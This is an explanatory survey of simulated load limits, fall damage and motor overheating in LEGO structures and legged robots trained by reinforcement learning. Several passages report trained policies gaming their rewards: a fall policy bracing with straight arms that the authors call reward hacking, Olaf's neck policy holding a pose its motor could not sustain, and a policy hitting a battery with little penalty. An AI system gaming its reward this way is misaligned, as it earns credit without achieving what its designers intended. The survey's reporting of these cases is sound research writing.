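LEGO bricks rarely break, but a load can lever two of them apart. The simulator therefore treats the bricks as rigid and gives each joint between them a maximum torque, which is higher when more studs connect the two bricks. The weight of every brick, along with any outside load, must pass through these joints from brick to brick until it reaches a fixed base plate. At each joint, the load exerts a torque equal to its weight times its horizontal distance from the joint.

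If a brick has several neighbours, they can share its load. The simulator accepts a structure if there is some way to divide all the loads so that no joint exceeds its maximum torque. Funes (2007) calls this calculation network torque propagation. It is similar to routing goods through roads with limited capacity, and can be solved with a standard method called linear programming. The rule is slightly too lenient, because real bricks may not divide the load in a way that works.

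Suppose two joints, one above the other, attach a bracket to a wall, and each can resist a torque of 0.15 newton metres. A load of 1 newton hanging 0.2 metres from the wall exerts 0.2 newton metres, so either joint would fail alone, but together they can hold the load.

Real bricks, however, differ in manufacture, age, dirt, temperature and humidity, as Funes notes in *Modeling and the Reality Gap*, a section of his doctoral thesis. The simulator allows for these differences by subtracting 20 per cent from the strength of every joint. The bracket's two joints then have a combined strength of 0.24 newton metres, which is still enough to hold a load of 1 newton. A load of 1.3 newtons would exert a torque of 0.26 newton metres, so the simulator would reject the bracket even though average bricks could hold it.

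A 20 per cent deduction guarantees a safety factor of at least 1.25 if the bricks are of average strength. This is well below the usual range for bone, but a collapsed LEGO bridge does little harm. Funes set the figure by intuition and thought that larger structures might need a different one. He compares the margin to the random noise that roboticists add to simulated sensors, since both make a design less dependent on exact values.

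As with the tyrannosaur, any failure disqualified a design, so only designs that the simulator classified as stable could join the population. The simplest task, which Funes describes in *Reaching a target point*, began with a base plate fixed to the edge of a table. Fitness depended on how close the structure came to a target point in the air, and the structure had to carry its own weight. A target straight out from the table produced a bridge, which the researchers built in the lab. Moving the target further away produced a longer bridge, and placing it below the table produced a descending scaffold.

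Joint limits keep the bridge task from being trivial. A longer reach puts more torque on the base, so the base must be stronger, and the extra bricks add weight that the joints must also carry. Without the limits, a single row of bricks could extend to the target, because no amount of torque would pull a joint apart.

The researchers also evolved a crane arm to lift half a kilogram. People designed the rotating base and gave it to the genetic algorithm as a set of constraints. Brandeis DEMO Lab's *Computer Evolution of Buildable Objects* includes a video of the finished crane lifting a half-kilogram roll of solder.

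A table was harder to evolve, because it had to hold a 50-gram weight anywhere on its surface. The fitness function in *Evolving three-dimensional Lego structures* (Funes, 2001) rewarded four goals in order: height, a surface that covered the target area, strength, and as few bricks as possible. Evolution first built upwards, then widened the top, strengthened it, and finally removed bricks. The last stage makes the safety margin especially important, because removing any brick the structure doesn't need improves its score. Funes includes a photograph of the finished table.

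The tyrannosaur work has no evidence comparable to these builds, in which real bricks carried real loads. The builds show that the simulator did not seriously overestimate the strength of those particular designs, but a few successes can't establish how often a design would fail, or whether a 10 per cent margin would have been enough. William Langdon's bibliography entry for Funes and Pollack notes that the data in one of the paper's tables appear to be wrong, so anyone repeating the work would do well to measure the joints again.

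The simulator models only structures at rest under gravity. It doesn't model joints loosening after repeated loading, or the crane's arm swinging or jerking. The fixed 20 per cent margin has to cover these effects as well as the differences between bricks.

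## Impacts, broken gears and falls in humanoid robots

The LEGO structures only had to hold steady loads. A walking robot's joints often bear their highest loads during sudden stops, such as when a foot lands or strikes a ball, and the part that breaks may be a gear inside the joint.

### How an impact reaches the gears

An electric motor turns fast but with little torque, so most robot joints have a gearbox that trades speed for torque. With a ratio of 100 to 1, the rotor (the spinning part of the motor) turns 100 times for each turn of the joint. The gearbox also makes the rotor harder to stop, because the rotor's inertia, measured at the joint, is multiplied by the square of the ratio, which is 10,000 in this case.

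In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) estimated the inertia of the geared rotor in a small humanoid's motors at 0.045 kg m². By comparison, a 0.3 kg weight 10 cm from the knee has an inertia of 0.003 kg m². The rotor can therefore resist a sudden stop much more than the lower leg does.

Suppose that the knee is turning at 4 radians per second when the foot lands, and that the ground stops it in 5 milliseconds. Stopping the rotor takes a torque of

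0.045 × 4 / 0.005 = 36 newton metres

which is almost nine times the 4.1 newton metres that the motor can produce. The gear teeth connect the rotor to the leg, so all of this torque passes through them, along with the knee's share of the body's weight and momentum. Real legs and gears flex a little, which lengthens the stop and lowers the peak.

A torque cap limits only the motor's own torque, so it doesn't protect the gears from impact loads that come from the ground. The simulator only adds the rotor's inertia to the mass matrix M, and the simulated joint survives any load.

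### Knee gears in soccer robots

Haarnoja's team at Google DeepMind trained the Robotis OP3, a 51 cm, 3.5 kg humanoid, to play one-on-one soccer. They trained the policies in MuJoCo, with a reward that included goals and forward speed, and ran them on real robots without further training. The team reported that highly dynamic gaits and kicks often put so much stress on the knees that gears broke.

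The team responded by penalising knee torque. MuJoCo calculates the torque that contacts and other constraints exert on the knee, and the penalty is the time integral of the peaks above 5 newton metres. Ordinary standing stays below this threshold, because the robot weighs about 34 newtons, and even if all of that weight acted 5 cm from one knee, the torque would be only 1.7 newton metres.

In the landing described above, the penalty would be (36 − 5) × 0.005 = 0.155. If the knee took 10 milliseconds to stop, the torque would halve to 18 newton metres, but the penalty would fall only to 0.13. It would reach zero if the stop lasted 36 milliseconds. A slightly softer landing therefore reduces the penalty only a little, although the steep fatigue laws described earlier imply that halving the peak could multiply a gear's life many times. The integral does have a practical advantage, because it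 varies less than the height of a simulated peak, which depends heavily on contact softness and time-step length.

The supplement to the paper describes the penalty more simply, as the size of the torque at the knees. This penalty has a weight of 0.01, and forward speed has a weight of 0.1. On that description, each newton metre of knee torque cancels the reward for 0.1 metres per second of forward speed.

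The trained robots still moved much faster than robots using the scripted movements available for the OP3. They walked at 0.57 metres per second instead of 0.20, an increase the team reports as 181 per cent. They also turned 302 per cent faster and got up in 63 per cent less time. With a run-up they kicked the ball 34 per cent faster, but from a standing start their kicks were slightly slower than the scripted one.

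Haarnoja and colleagues write that the resulting policies "rarely broke knee gears", but they don't count breakages before or after the change. They credit the improvement to both the knee penalty and a reward for staying upright, and they didn't test the penalty alone. Their experiments removed only two reward terms, both of which encouraged speed. The team had also added bumpers to the robots and modified the hip joints to reduce fatigue breakages. The hips still worked loose and needed regular maintenance, a kind of wear that a knee penalty doesn't address.

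The broken gears could have come from an exploit, since the reward encouraged speed and goals, and harder impacts may have helped with both. Speeds remained high with the penalty, which suggests that much of the stress was avoidable and would make it a side effect rather than an exploit. But the scripted gait is too cautious a baseline to settle the question. A better test would compare the same policy trained with and without the penalty, which the team could have done in simulation.

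### Penalties for hard landings

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) lists two penalties for landing impacts. One grows with the square of the foot force above 1,100 newtons. The other applies when the foot is within 10 cm of the ground and moving up or down faster than 1.5 metres per second. The speed penalty can act before contact, while the policy can still slow the foot, and it doesn't depend on how the simulator calculates contact forces.

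A one-legged robot that does flips has a penalty closer to the load on the gears. In *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques* (2025), the program converts each contact impulse λ (force multiplied by time) into a torque at the joints:

τ = Jᵀ λ / Δt

where Δt is the length of a simulation step and Jᵀ has the same role as in the equation of motion. The program averages the size of this torque over the simulation steps between two actions of the policy, and the reward penalises high values. Above a critical load, the episode also ends with a probability of 50 per cent, to represent permanent damage. An overload thus costs the policy, on average, half of the reward it could still have earned. The averaging can hide short spikes. If there are four simulation steps between actions, a spike that lasts for one of them counts at a quarter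 of its height.

Disney's walking robot of the snowman Olaf, which is 89 cm tall and weighs 14.9 kg, provides a direct comparison on hardware. In *Olaf*, Müller, Knoop and colleagues (2025) wanted quieter footsteps because harsh ones made the character less believable. Their penalty is the square of the change in the foot's vertical speed from one simulation step to the next. A foot that drops at 0.5 metres per second and stops in one step incurs a penalty of 0.25. If it slows evenly over ten steps, the total is 0.025. This penalty favours spreading out the impact much more strongly than the soccer robots' integral does. The team capped it because the physics engine can produce very large speed changes on contact, which could destabilise training.

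Over a five-minute run on the real robot, the penalty lowered the mean sound level by 13.5 decibels compared with a policy trained without it, about a 22-fold reduction in sound power. The robot still followed the animators' walk closely, although the penalty smoothed out small details such as a dip of the foot in mid-swing. Most of the noise was therefore a side effect that the walk didn't require. Müller and colleagues also expect less wear, but they measured sound, not gear loads or breakages. They dealt with overheating in the neck motors separately.

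### Broken robots during agile motions

Larger humanoids break too. In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained the 1.35-metre Unitree G1 humanoid to copy jumps, kicks and athletes' celebrations from videos of people. The policies copied these motions less well on the real robot than in the simulator. To correct the simulator, the team recorded the real robot's attempts and trained a second network to adjust the simulated actions until the simulated motion matched the recordings.

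Two G1 robots broke "to some extent" during Gao and colleagues' experiments. The researchers describe the motions as highly stressful for the hardware, but they attribute the failures to overheating motors and don't identify impacts as the cause. The failures also limited the research. Correcting all 23 joints would have required more than 400 recorded clips, so the team collected 100 and corrected only the ankles.

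The reward penalised torques, speeds and joint angles beyond their limits, but it had no term for heat or impact. The correction network didn't fill this gap. Because it learned from recorded motion, it could make a simulated robot jump as weakly as the real one but couldn't measure the strain on the motors. Gao and colleagues suggest damage-aware policies as future work.

It is unclear whether this damage came from an exploit. The researchers chose the motions and rewarded the policy for copying them, so even a careful policy would have had to work the motors hard. A gentler policy might have copied the same jumps as accurately, which would make the extra strain a side effect, but Gao and colleagues didn't train one for comparison.

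### Training robots to fall

Many training programs end the episode when the robot falls, as Haarnoja and colleagues did when they trained their robots to score goals. This trains the policy to avoid falling but not to land gently. Several groups have since trained separate policies for the fall.

Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeFall*, run a small neural network alongside the G1's walking policy to predict when a fall has become unavoidable. In tests it gave about 0.4 seconds of warning and misclassified 0.06 per cent of stable states as falls. A second policy then takes control. Its reward penalises three kinds of load:

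- contact force on each part, with a weight of 1,000 for fragile parts such as the head and hands, 1 for the shins and shoulders, and 0.5 for the torso, thighs and elbows
- force through each joint, compared with a limit from the robot's specifications
- outside torque on each joint above the motor's maximum rating

The team compared this policy with three simpler responses in more than 5,000 simulated falls. In damping mode, the joints resist movement but don't hold a position. The table gives the average peak loads.

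| Response to the fall | Joint torque (Nm) | Contact force (N) | Contact with protected parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running the walking policy | 613 | 4,036 | 99% |
| Hold a standing pose | 402 | 3,132 | 82% |
| Switch to damping mode | 304 | 3,138 | 56% |
| SafeFall | 132 | 1,279 | 0.7% |

Meng and colleagues report 78.4 per cent less joint torque and 68.3 per cent less contact force than with the walking policy. Damping mode is a fairer comparison, because an engineer could switch to it without training a policy for falls. Compared with damping mode, the reductions are 57 and 59 per cent.

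Meng and colleagues used motion capture on the real G1 and found that the largest impulse over 100 milliseconds was 22.1 per cent lower with SafeFall than in damping mode. This supports the simulated results, but it doesn't confirm the larger reductions in torque and contact force, which the team didn't measure on the real robot. Even with SafeFall, the highest simulated joint torque averaged 2.47 times the motor's rating. The team argues that motors can usually withstand three to five times their continuous rating briefly.

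The damage from these falls was mostly a side effect, since the walking policy received no reward for landing badly. SafeFall takes over only when the robot can no longer stay up, so apart from rare false alarms, it reduces the damage without changing how the robot walks.

### Exploits in training for falls

A reward for safe falling can produce an exploit. Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025), in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, first rewarded the G1 for bracing itself with its arms. The simulated robot pushed its arms straight against the ground, which would probably have broken a real robot's joints. Shi's team calls this reward hacking, meaning that the policy earned the reward without achieving its purpose. It is the clearest exploit among these humanoid studies, though it arose partly because the reward was for bracing rather than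 reducing damage, and partly because the simulated arms could take any load.

The team then dropped the reward for bracing and penalised contact forces, large torques and joints hitting the ends of their range. The robot still used its arms, but bent them into a triangle that spread the load over several joints. Shi and colleagues tested this policy in simulation with pushes of up to 750 newtons and with failed leg motors. It produced lower contact forces and less kinetic energy than the original walking policy, holding a fixed pose or switching the motors off, though the joints hit the ends of their range slightly harder than with a fixed pose. The team also pushed a real G1, which braced itself in the same way, but they report no measured forces.

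Studies rank the baselines differently. Switching the motors off was the worst response in Shi and colleagues' tests, and *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) also reports the highest accelerations and joint forces when a G1 simply collapses. Meng and colleagues found the walking policy worst, but they didn't test a robot with no motor torque. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the walking policy also led to higher contact forces than holding a fixed pose. A policy that has learned only to stay upright may make an unavoidable fall worse.

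The choice of weights also affects which parts take the damage. SafeFall gives the hands a very high weight, and its robot turns them upwards and lands on its elbows. Shi and colleagues gave extra protection to the head, torso and pelvis but not to the hands, and their policy put more force on the wrists. Both groups used a G1, so a buyer with expensive robotic hands might prefer the first policy.

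### The cost of a soft landing

Strauch, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Crash Course*, trained a 16.2 kg Disney robot to fall softly and finish in a pose chosen by the user. Their damage measure combines the acceleration of the robot's body with the square of the contact force on each part. They weighted the parts based on earlier breakages, with 4 for the head, 3 for the shoulders, 2 for the elbows and 1 for the pelvis and legs. In simulation, impact forces were much lower under the trained policy than when the robot's motors were off, weakly damped or frozen in place.

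To test the weights, the team treated a battery pack on the robot's back as a fragile part. When they raised the weight assigned to it from 1 to 5, the force on the battery in the worst 5 per cent of falls dropped from at least 3,322 newtons to at least 811. In more than half of the falls, the battery no longer took any impact. But the average error in the final joint angles rose from 0.32 to 0.42 radians. Some of the original accuracy had therefore depended on a small exploit, hitting the battery with little penalty. More generally, Strauch and colleagues found that a higher penalty on contact force made the falls softer but the final poses less accurate.

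The real robot fell repeatedly into ten different poses without noticeable damage. The team didn't compare these falls with unprotected ones, so the test doesn't show how much damage the policy prevented. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026), a humanoid with soft protective material learned to land on its protected parts and also fell repeatedly without structural damage. That team trained the policy to imitate example falls because ordinary reinforcement learning often failed to find a stable solution.

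The forces in a fall are difficult to calculate. In a simulator, the collision shapes of neighbouring body parts can overlap slightly, which makes the solver produce enormous forces that no real robot would experience. Meng and colleagues therefore left out contacts between neighbouring parts and used the forces through the joints instead. Strauch and colleagues capped contact forces at 10,000 newtons during training. The contact penalty is then the same for a blow of 15,000 newtons as for one of 10,000, so it does not train the policy to favour the lighter one.

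SafeFall works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, but falls on stairs and ledges often do the most damage. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) addresses this limitation with a policy that uses vision to guide how the robot falls and gets up on varied terrain.

*Continue, Abort, or Fall* (2026) adds a third option between finishing an acrobatic movement and falling. If a flip goes wrong, the robot can switch in mid-air to a policy that abandons the flip and lands on its feet, or to one that protects its head and hands in a fall. Head and hand contact is the main source of hardware damage in these manoeuvres, and the method sharply reduced contact with both in simulations of the G1 and the LimX Oli, another humanoid. It can also supervise a policy still in training, when failed flips are likely.

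## Motor heat in legged robots

A gear can break in a single step, but a motor usually takes longer to overheat, from under a minute to a few hours, and the robot moves normally until then. Gao and colleagues blamed overheating for the failure of their two G1 humanoids. *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (Inami, Sato and colleagues, 2026) describes another G1 that raced at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. Before the team took measures against heat, the robot's firmware stopped the motors after about 50 metres of running, and the robot fell.

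### How a motor heats up and cools

A motor's winding produces heat in proportion to the square of the current flowing through it. Torque is roughly proportional to current, so doubling the torque produces about four times as much heat. A motor that holds a bent knee still does no mechanical work, but its winding heats anyway.

The simplest thermal model treats the motor as a single lump of metal:

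C dT/dt = P − (T − T_air)/R

Here T is the motor's temperature and P is the heating power in watts. The heat capacity C is the energy needed to warm the motor by one degree. The thermal resistance R is how many degrees hotter than the air the motor must be to lose one watt. At constant power, the temperature settles at T_air + PR, where T_air is the air temperature. It covers 63 per cent of the distance to that value in one time constant, R × C.

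In *RAIPAL*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured the thermal resistance and heat capacity of the seven joints of a humanoid arm. One shoulder motor had values of 1.09 degrees per watt and 763 joules per degree, which give a time constant of about 14 minutes. A steady 30 watts of heat would warm this motor by 21 degrees in the first 14 minutes and eventually by 33 degrees. The other joints have time constants of up to about 20 minutes.

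Under a very heavy load, heat builds up faster than it can spread into the arm, so the time a motor can last is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the torque. The upper-arm motors can hold 180 newton metres for 26 seconds, so by this rule they could hold 90 newton metres for about 104 seconds. By the same rule they could hold 56 newton metres for only four and a half minutes, but Kim and colleagues rate them for 30. They last longer than the rule predicts because much of the heat escapes over that time.

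Robots shut down to protect themselves when a motor gets too hot, and a legged robot can't walk with a motor missing. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, studied the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that weighs about 16 kg. It shuts down when any of its twelve leg motors reaches about 86 °C. With the manufacturer's own controller and no load, it can walk at 1 metre per second in a 27 °C room for about two hours before it overheats, with charge still left in its battery.

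### Payloads that only a simulated robot can carry

In *FALCON*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained humanoids to walk while forces act on their hands, as happens when a robot carries a box or pulls a cart. For each arm posture, the training program subtracted the torque needed to hold up the arm from each joint's torque limit, and calculated how much force at the hand the remaining torque could resist. It then drew random forces from within that range.

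The team tested the trained policy in MuJoCo with capped torques but no thermal model. The simulated G1 carried more than 3 kg in each hand while walking at the commanded speed. On the real G1, the motors overheated quickly, especially at the wrists, and the robot struggled to carry more than 2 kg per arm.

The cap on the simulated wrist did not account for how long the wrist had to hold the load. If the payload supplied all the torque at the wrist, going from 2 to 3 kg would multiply the heat by 2.25. Pulling a cart took up to 100 newtons, but the real robot managed it without much trouble because it needed high torque only in short bursts.

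This is more a failure to predict what the robot can do than an exploit learned in training. The arms had to follow commanded joint angles, and holding 3 kg in a given posture takes about the same torque under any policy. A policy has more freedom in how it moves the legs, because many different gaits can produce the same walking speed.

### The hottest motor and the total load

Reward functions for walking robots often include a penalty on total torque or energy. This reduces the robot's total heat, but the robot stops when any one motor overheats. Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with a Go2 that has wheels on its feet, in *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W*.

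Under the manufacturer's controller, the robot rolled with its wheels on the ground and its legs slowly spread outwards, so the hip motors had to work increasingly hard to hold the body up. These motors sit inside the body, where they probably cool less well than the other motors. Matsuzawa and colleagues trained a policy that makes the robot lift each foot about twice a second as it rolls, which brings the legs back under the hips. The reward penalised uneven torque across the four legs and abrupt changes of action. When the researchers returned both penalties to their earlier, weaker settings, training produced ordinary rolling again.

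The two controllers were compared outdoors at 1 metre per second, in air of about 28 °C. The table gives the average squared torque per motor, a rough measure of heating.

| Motor | Manufacturer's controller (N²m²) | Trained policy (N²m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Hip | 20.5 | 7.8 |
| Thigh | 2.7 | 17.7 |
| Calf | 16.7 | 19.7 |
| Wheel | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Total | 40.3 | 46.3 |

With the manufacturer's controller, a hip motor reached 84 °C after 34 minutes and the robot shut down. With the trained policy, total squared torque was 15 per cent higher, yet the hottest motor levelled off at around 60 °C. A penalty on this total would have favoured the controller that overheated the motor. The thigh motors worked almost as hard under the trained policy as the hip motors had under the manufacturer's controller, but they stayed much cooler, which supports the idea that the hips cool poorly.

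With the foot-lifting policy, the robot later went around a 2.8 km public course six times without overheating. That result is weaker evidence than the direct comparison because the air was only 7 to 13 °C. In simulation, the policy reliably climbed stairs with steps only up to 7 cm high, compared with 23 cm for a policy trained on rougher ground. The rough-ground policy concentrated heat in particular joints, so the team used it only for difficult ground such as stairs.

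One simple way to protect the busiest motor is to penalise torque raised to a higher power. In *Brace Yourself*, Zhang, Lehnert and colleagues (2026) trained a G1 to lean on a surface with one hand while it pressed on something with the other. The shoulder motor that swings the arm forwards was always the first to approach its thermal limit. Their penalty divides each joint's torque by its maximum, raises the result to the fourth power, averages over the arm's joints and takes the square root.

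Two identical joints might be able to do a task either with one at 80 per cent of its maximum torque and the other at 20 per cent, or with both at 60 per cent. The squares add up to 0.68 for the uneven split and 0.72 for the even one, so a squared penalty favours the uneven split. The fourth powers add up to 0.41 for the uneven split and 0.26 for the even one, so a fourth-power penalty favours sharing the load. The team switched this penalty on gradually, after the policies had learned the task. Their experiments measured force and position errors, not temperatures, so they don't show how much cooler the shoulder became.

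A fourth-power penalty still treats all motors as if they cooled equally well, but the thigh and hip motors of the wheeled Go2 suggest that they don't. A more accurate penalty needs an estimate of motor temperature.

### Why short episodes hide the heat

Adding temperature to a simulator is fairly easy, but training on it is hard. Ségas and colleagues put the problem in numbers for the Go2. Suppose that a policy changes its gait in a way that adds 10 watts of heat to one motor. The motor's heat capacity is 421 joules per degree, so over 20 seconds, a typical length for an episode, the temperature rises by an extra

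10 × 20 / 421 ≈ 0.48 °C

If the robot kept up that gait, the motor would eventually settle about 20 degrees hotter.

The values that Ségas and colleagues measured roughly account for the 20 degrees. At a walking speed of 1 metre per second, a front calf motor loses about 0.27 watts to the air for every degree of extra temperature. It loses about another 0.18 watts per degree through the thigh motor beside it, which passes the heat on to the air and the body. Dividing 10 watts by the total of 0.45 watts per degree gives 22 degrees. The same figures give a time constant of about 16 minutes, or nearly fifty 20-second episodes.

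Reinforcement learning has to determine which actions led to a better or worse reward, a problem known as credit assignment, and half a degree is a very weak signal for this. If episodes start at different temperatures, as they must for the policy to train on hot motors, the starting temperature affects the final temperature far more than the gait does. An inefficient gait that starts at 40 °C will finish the episode much cooler than an efficient one that starts at 70 °C.

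Several teams have left motor temperature out of their simulations. Matsuzawa and colleagues did so partly because heating takes tens of minutes and is hard to reproduce within an episode. Inami and colleagues considered motor heating too difficult to simulate and instead penalised squared torque at the forward-swinging hip joint, the hottest joint in their practice runs.

Their simulator did include one effect of heat. A simple thermal model weakened the motors during an episode, as heat weakens real motors. The policy couldn't observe this and had to keep running anyway. The aim was to make the policy robust to weaker motors, not to reduce heating.

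### Limiting the rate of heating

The Disney team that built the snowman robot Olaf trained directly on temperature. Olaf has a large, heavy head on a slim neck inside a costume, so the neck motors are small and surrounded by warm air. Müller and colleagues modelled each neck motor's temperature as

dT/dt = −0.038 (T − 43.9) + 0.377 τ²

with time in seconds and torque τ in newton metres. They fitted the three numbers to 20 minutes of recordings. On a separate 10-minute recording, the predicted temperatures were wrong by 1.9 degrees on average. The model implies that a steady torque of about 1.9 newton metres would eventually bring the motor to 80 °C, the team's chosen limit.

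A penalty that applied only above 80 °C would come too late, because a hot motor can't cool immediately. Müller and colleagues used a control barrier function, a method from control theory that turns a limit on a slow quantity into a limit on how fast it may change:

dT/dt ≤ γ (80 − T)

With γ set to 0.312, a motor at 75 °C may warm by at most 1.56 degrees per second. At 80 °C it may not warm at all, and at 85 °C it must cool by at least 1.56 degrees per second. The penalty is the amount by which the heating rate exceeds this limit. The policy's torque changes the heating rate immediately, so the penalty responds much sooner than the temperature does.

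The value of γ is based on how fast the motor can cool. With no torque, a motor at 85 °C cools by 0.038 × (85 − 43.9), or 1.56 degrees per second. A larger γ would require faster cooling than this, so the policy would lose reward whatever it did. Above 85 °C, the reward uses 85 in place of the true temperature, so the required cooling rate stops increasing.

The policy receives the motor temperatures as inputs. In a test on the real robot, Olaf looked up and slowly turned his head from side to side. Without the thermal reward, the motor that tilts the neck reached 100 °C within 40 seconds, and the team stopped the test to protect the motor. With the thermal reward, Olaf continued for an hour, and the motor averaged 77.3 °C over the last minute.

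At first the thermal policy used less torque and followed the animation almost as accurately, so some of the baseline's heat was a side effect. Near the temperature limit, the policy brought the head closer to level, which briefly took extra torque but reduced the torque needed afterwards. This also made the pose less accurate, with an average joint error of 0.14 radians (about 8 degrees) at the end of the hour. The baseline had earned reward by holding the head up for longer than the motor could sustain, so that part of its behaviour was an exploit.

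Olaf's neck is relatively easy to train for because its thermal model has a time constant of about 26 seconds, so one episode can contain a large part of the heating. The leg motors of a walking robot heat up far more slowly and also warm one another.

### A thermal model of the whole robot

In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) applied the barrier method to the Unitree A1, another small four-legged robot. Their thermal model is a network in which each of the twelve motors is a node with its own temperature, and two more nodes represent the onboard computer and the surrounding air. Heat flows between neighbouring nodes in proportion to their temperature difference.

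The simulator updated this network 50 times a second. Episodes lasted only 20 seconds, so Qian and colleagues started the motors at random temperatures up to 10 degrees above their 60 °C limit. They also added random loads of up to 4 kg and steady pushes, because motors in an unloaded robot seldom overheated. Like Olaf's policy, this one received the motor temperatures and lost reward for heating a hot motor too quickly.

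On the real A1, with a 3 kg load and a commanded speed of 1 metre per second, a policy trained without the thermal reward overheated a front knee motor in about 7 minutes. The policy trained with that reward walked for about 27 minutes, until the battery ran out, and no motor passed the temperature limit. The researchers couldn't give both outdoor runs the same starting temperatures, so the exact ratio between the two times is uncertain.

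To find out how the thermal policy reduced heating, Qian and colleagues compared the two gaits in simulation with a 4 kg load on one side. The feet pushed on the ground about as hard in both gaits, but the thermal policy carried the body higher, pitched it more and took quicker steps. This posture turns joint torque into upward force more efficiently.

A robot's posture can greatly affect how much heat its motors produce. If the ground pushes up on a foot with 100 newtons and the knee is 10 cm to one side of the foot, the knee needs 10 newton metres of torque. Straightening the leg until the knee is 7 cm to the side reduces the torque to 7 newton metres. The motor then produces about half as much heat, even though the ground force is the same.

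The policy used this cautious gait even when the motors were cold, which Qian and colleagues say limits its performance on steep slopes and stairs. They had trained it only on nearly flat ground.

Ségas and colleagues object to the reward itself because the same gait heats a cold motor faster than a hot one, and doesn't heat the motor further once it reaches its steady temperature. The rate of heating therefore depends on the motor's temperature at the start of the episode as well as on the gait. The barrier reward partly allows for this by permitting faster heating in cooler motors, but it doesn't measure how hot the motor would eventually become.

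### A separate policy for hot motors

Wan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*, tried to remove the caution in cold conditions. They argue that a single network can't easily represent both an agile gait and a heat-saving one, especially if the thermal penalty has a large weight. When they added a thermal reward and kept training a policy on rough terrain it could already cross, the robot ended up standing still.

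Wan and colleagues' solution uses two policies. They first trained a walking policy with no information about heat and then froze it. A second network, called a residual policy, receives the motor temperatures and adds a correction to each of the first policy's actions. Its reward penalises heating, with a weight that they describe as almost zero in cool motors and rising steeply above about 50 °C. A second penalty, on the size of the corrections, keeps them small when they aren't needed to limit heating.

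In simulated tests, the A1 carried a 3 kg load over 10 cm stairs and 20-degree slopes. With the motors starting at 30 °C, the combined policy did about as well as the walking policy alone. From 50 °C, it took about 7.1 seconds to cross the terrain instead of 6.7. From 58 °C, just below the limit, the motors overheated in about 70 per cent of trials with the walking policy and in fewer than 10 per cent with the combined policy.

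That last figure came with a large loss in path tracking. From the hot start, the combined policy drifted off its planned path in about 70 per cent of trials on stairs and 45 per cent on slopes, turning the robot away from the climb when the motors were heating quickly. This may be better than a shutdown halfway up a staircase, but the robot still fails at its task.

Outdoors, the real A1 followed a 650-metre route over slopes, grass, cobblestones and stairs. The walking policy overheated a front knee motor after about 5 minutes, before the halfway point. With the residual policy, the robot finished the route in about 13 minutes, and its hottest motor stayed below 50 °C. The run stopped at the end of the route, so it did not measure how long the robot could have kept going. A single thermal policy trained on nearly flat ground fell while descending a flight of stairs.

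The residual policy's corrections grew as the motors warmed, although the run never reached the temperatures at which the penalty becomes severe. The policy therefore began limiting heat early, and the robot had little need for the drastic turns seen in simulation when the motors started hot.

### Predicting where the temperature will settle

Ségas and colleagues instead trained a policy that never receives a temperature. Their reward uses a thermal model to calculate how hot each motor would become if the robot continued its current gait indefinitely. When the gait changes, this predicted temperature changes within about a second, though the real motor would take many minutes to reach it.

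Their thermal network for the Go2 has 13 nodes, one for each motor and one for the body. The temperature T of a motor follows

C dT/dt = Q − g_air (T − T_air) − Σ g_k (T − T_k)

where Q is the heat produced in the motor, g_air measures how easily heat escapes to the air, and each g_k measures how easily it flows to a neighbouring node with temperature T_k. Cooling to the air improves with walking speed, but less for the rear legs, which walk in the wake of the front ones. The strongest link between nodes joins each calf motor to the thigh motor beside it.

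The heat Q has three sources. The winding produces 0.494 watts times the square of the torque in newton metres, so a thigh motor at 25 °C and 10 newton metres produces about 49 watts. At 80 °C the copper's resistance is higher, so the same torque produces about 60 watts. Friction adds 0.244 watts for each radian per second of joint speed, and the motor's electronics add a constant 1.9 watts. Calf motors have an extra gear stage, so they need less motor torque for the same joint torque. In calf motors, 29 per cent of the winding heat goes straight into the body.

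Ségas and colleagues fitted the model's 22 parameters to two recordings of more than four hours each. Temperatures alone could not determine the parameters, because doubling every heat source, heat capacity and conductance in the model would leave its temperatures unchanged. So the team also measured the electrical power drawn from the battery. When they fitted the same model to temperatures alone, it estimated the robot's idle power at 18 watts instead of the measured 44.

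The model's average error was below 1 degree across 21 other recordings, which included a second robot, different gaits, loads of up to 10 kg and ten runs that ended in thermal shutdown. This is strong evidence that the model works for the Go2, but a robot with a different layout would need its own measurements.

The program finds the steady temperatures by setting every dT/dt to zero. The heat capacities then drop out, leaving 13 linear equations with 13 unknown temperatures. Solving them takes microseconds, so the simulator can do it at every step for every simulated robot.

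The equations use typical torques and speeds for the gait rather than the values at one instant, so the program keeps a running average of squared torque and joint speed over about one second. It must square the torque before averaging it. A torque that alternates between 5 and 15 newton metres has the same average as a steady 10, but its average square is 125 instead of 100, so it produces 25 per cent more heat.

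Ségas and colleagues assume an air temperature of 30 °C. They calculate cooling from the commanded walking speed instead of the actual speed, which keeps the policy from exploiting the cooling term.

### Targeting the hottest joints

The reward then has to combine twelve predicted temperatures into one number. Ségas and colleagues first convert each temperature into a score x, which is 0 at 40 °C or below and rises by 1 for every 40 degrees above that. A motor heading for 60 °C scores 0.5 and a motor heading for 80 °C scores 1. They combine the scores with a power mean:

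penalty = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + x₁₂ᵖ) / 12)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p grows, the result approaches the highest of the twelve scores. The team chose p = 20.

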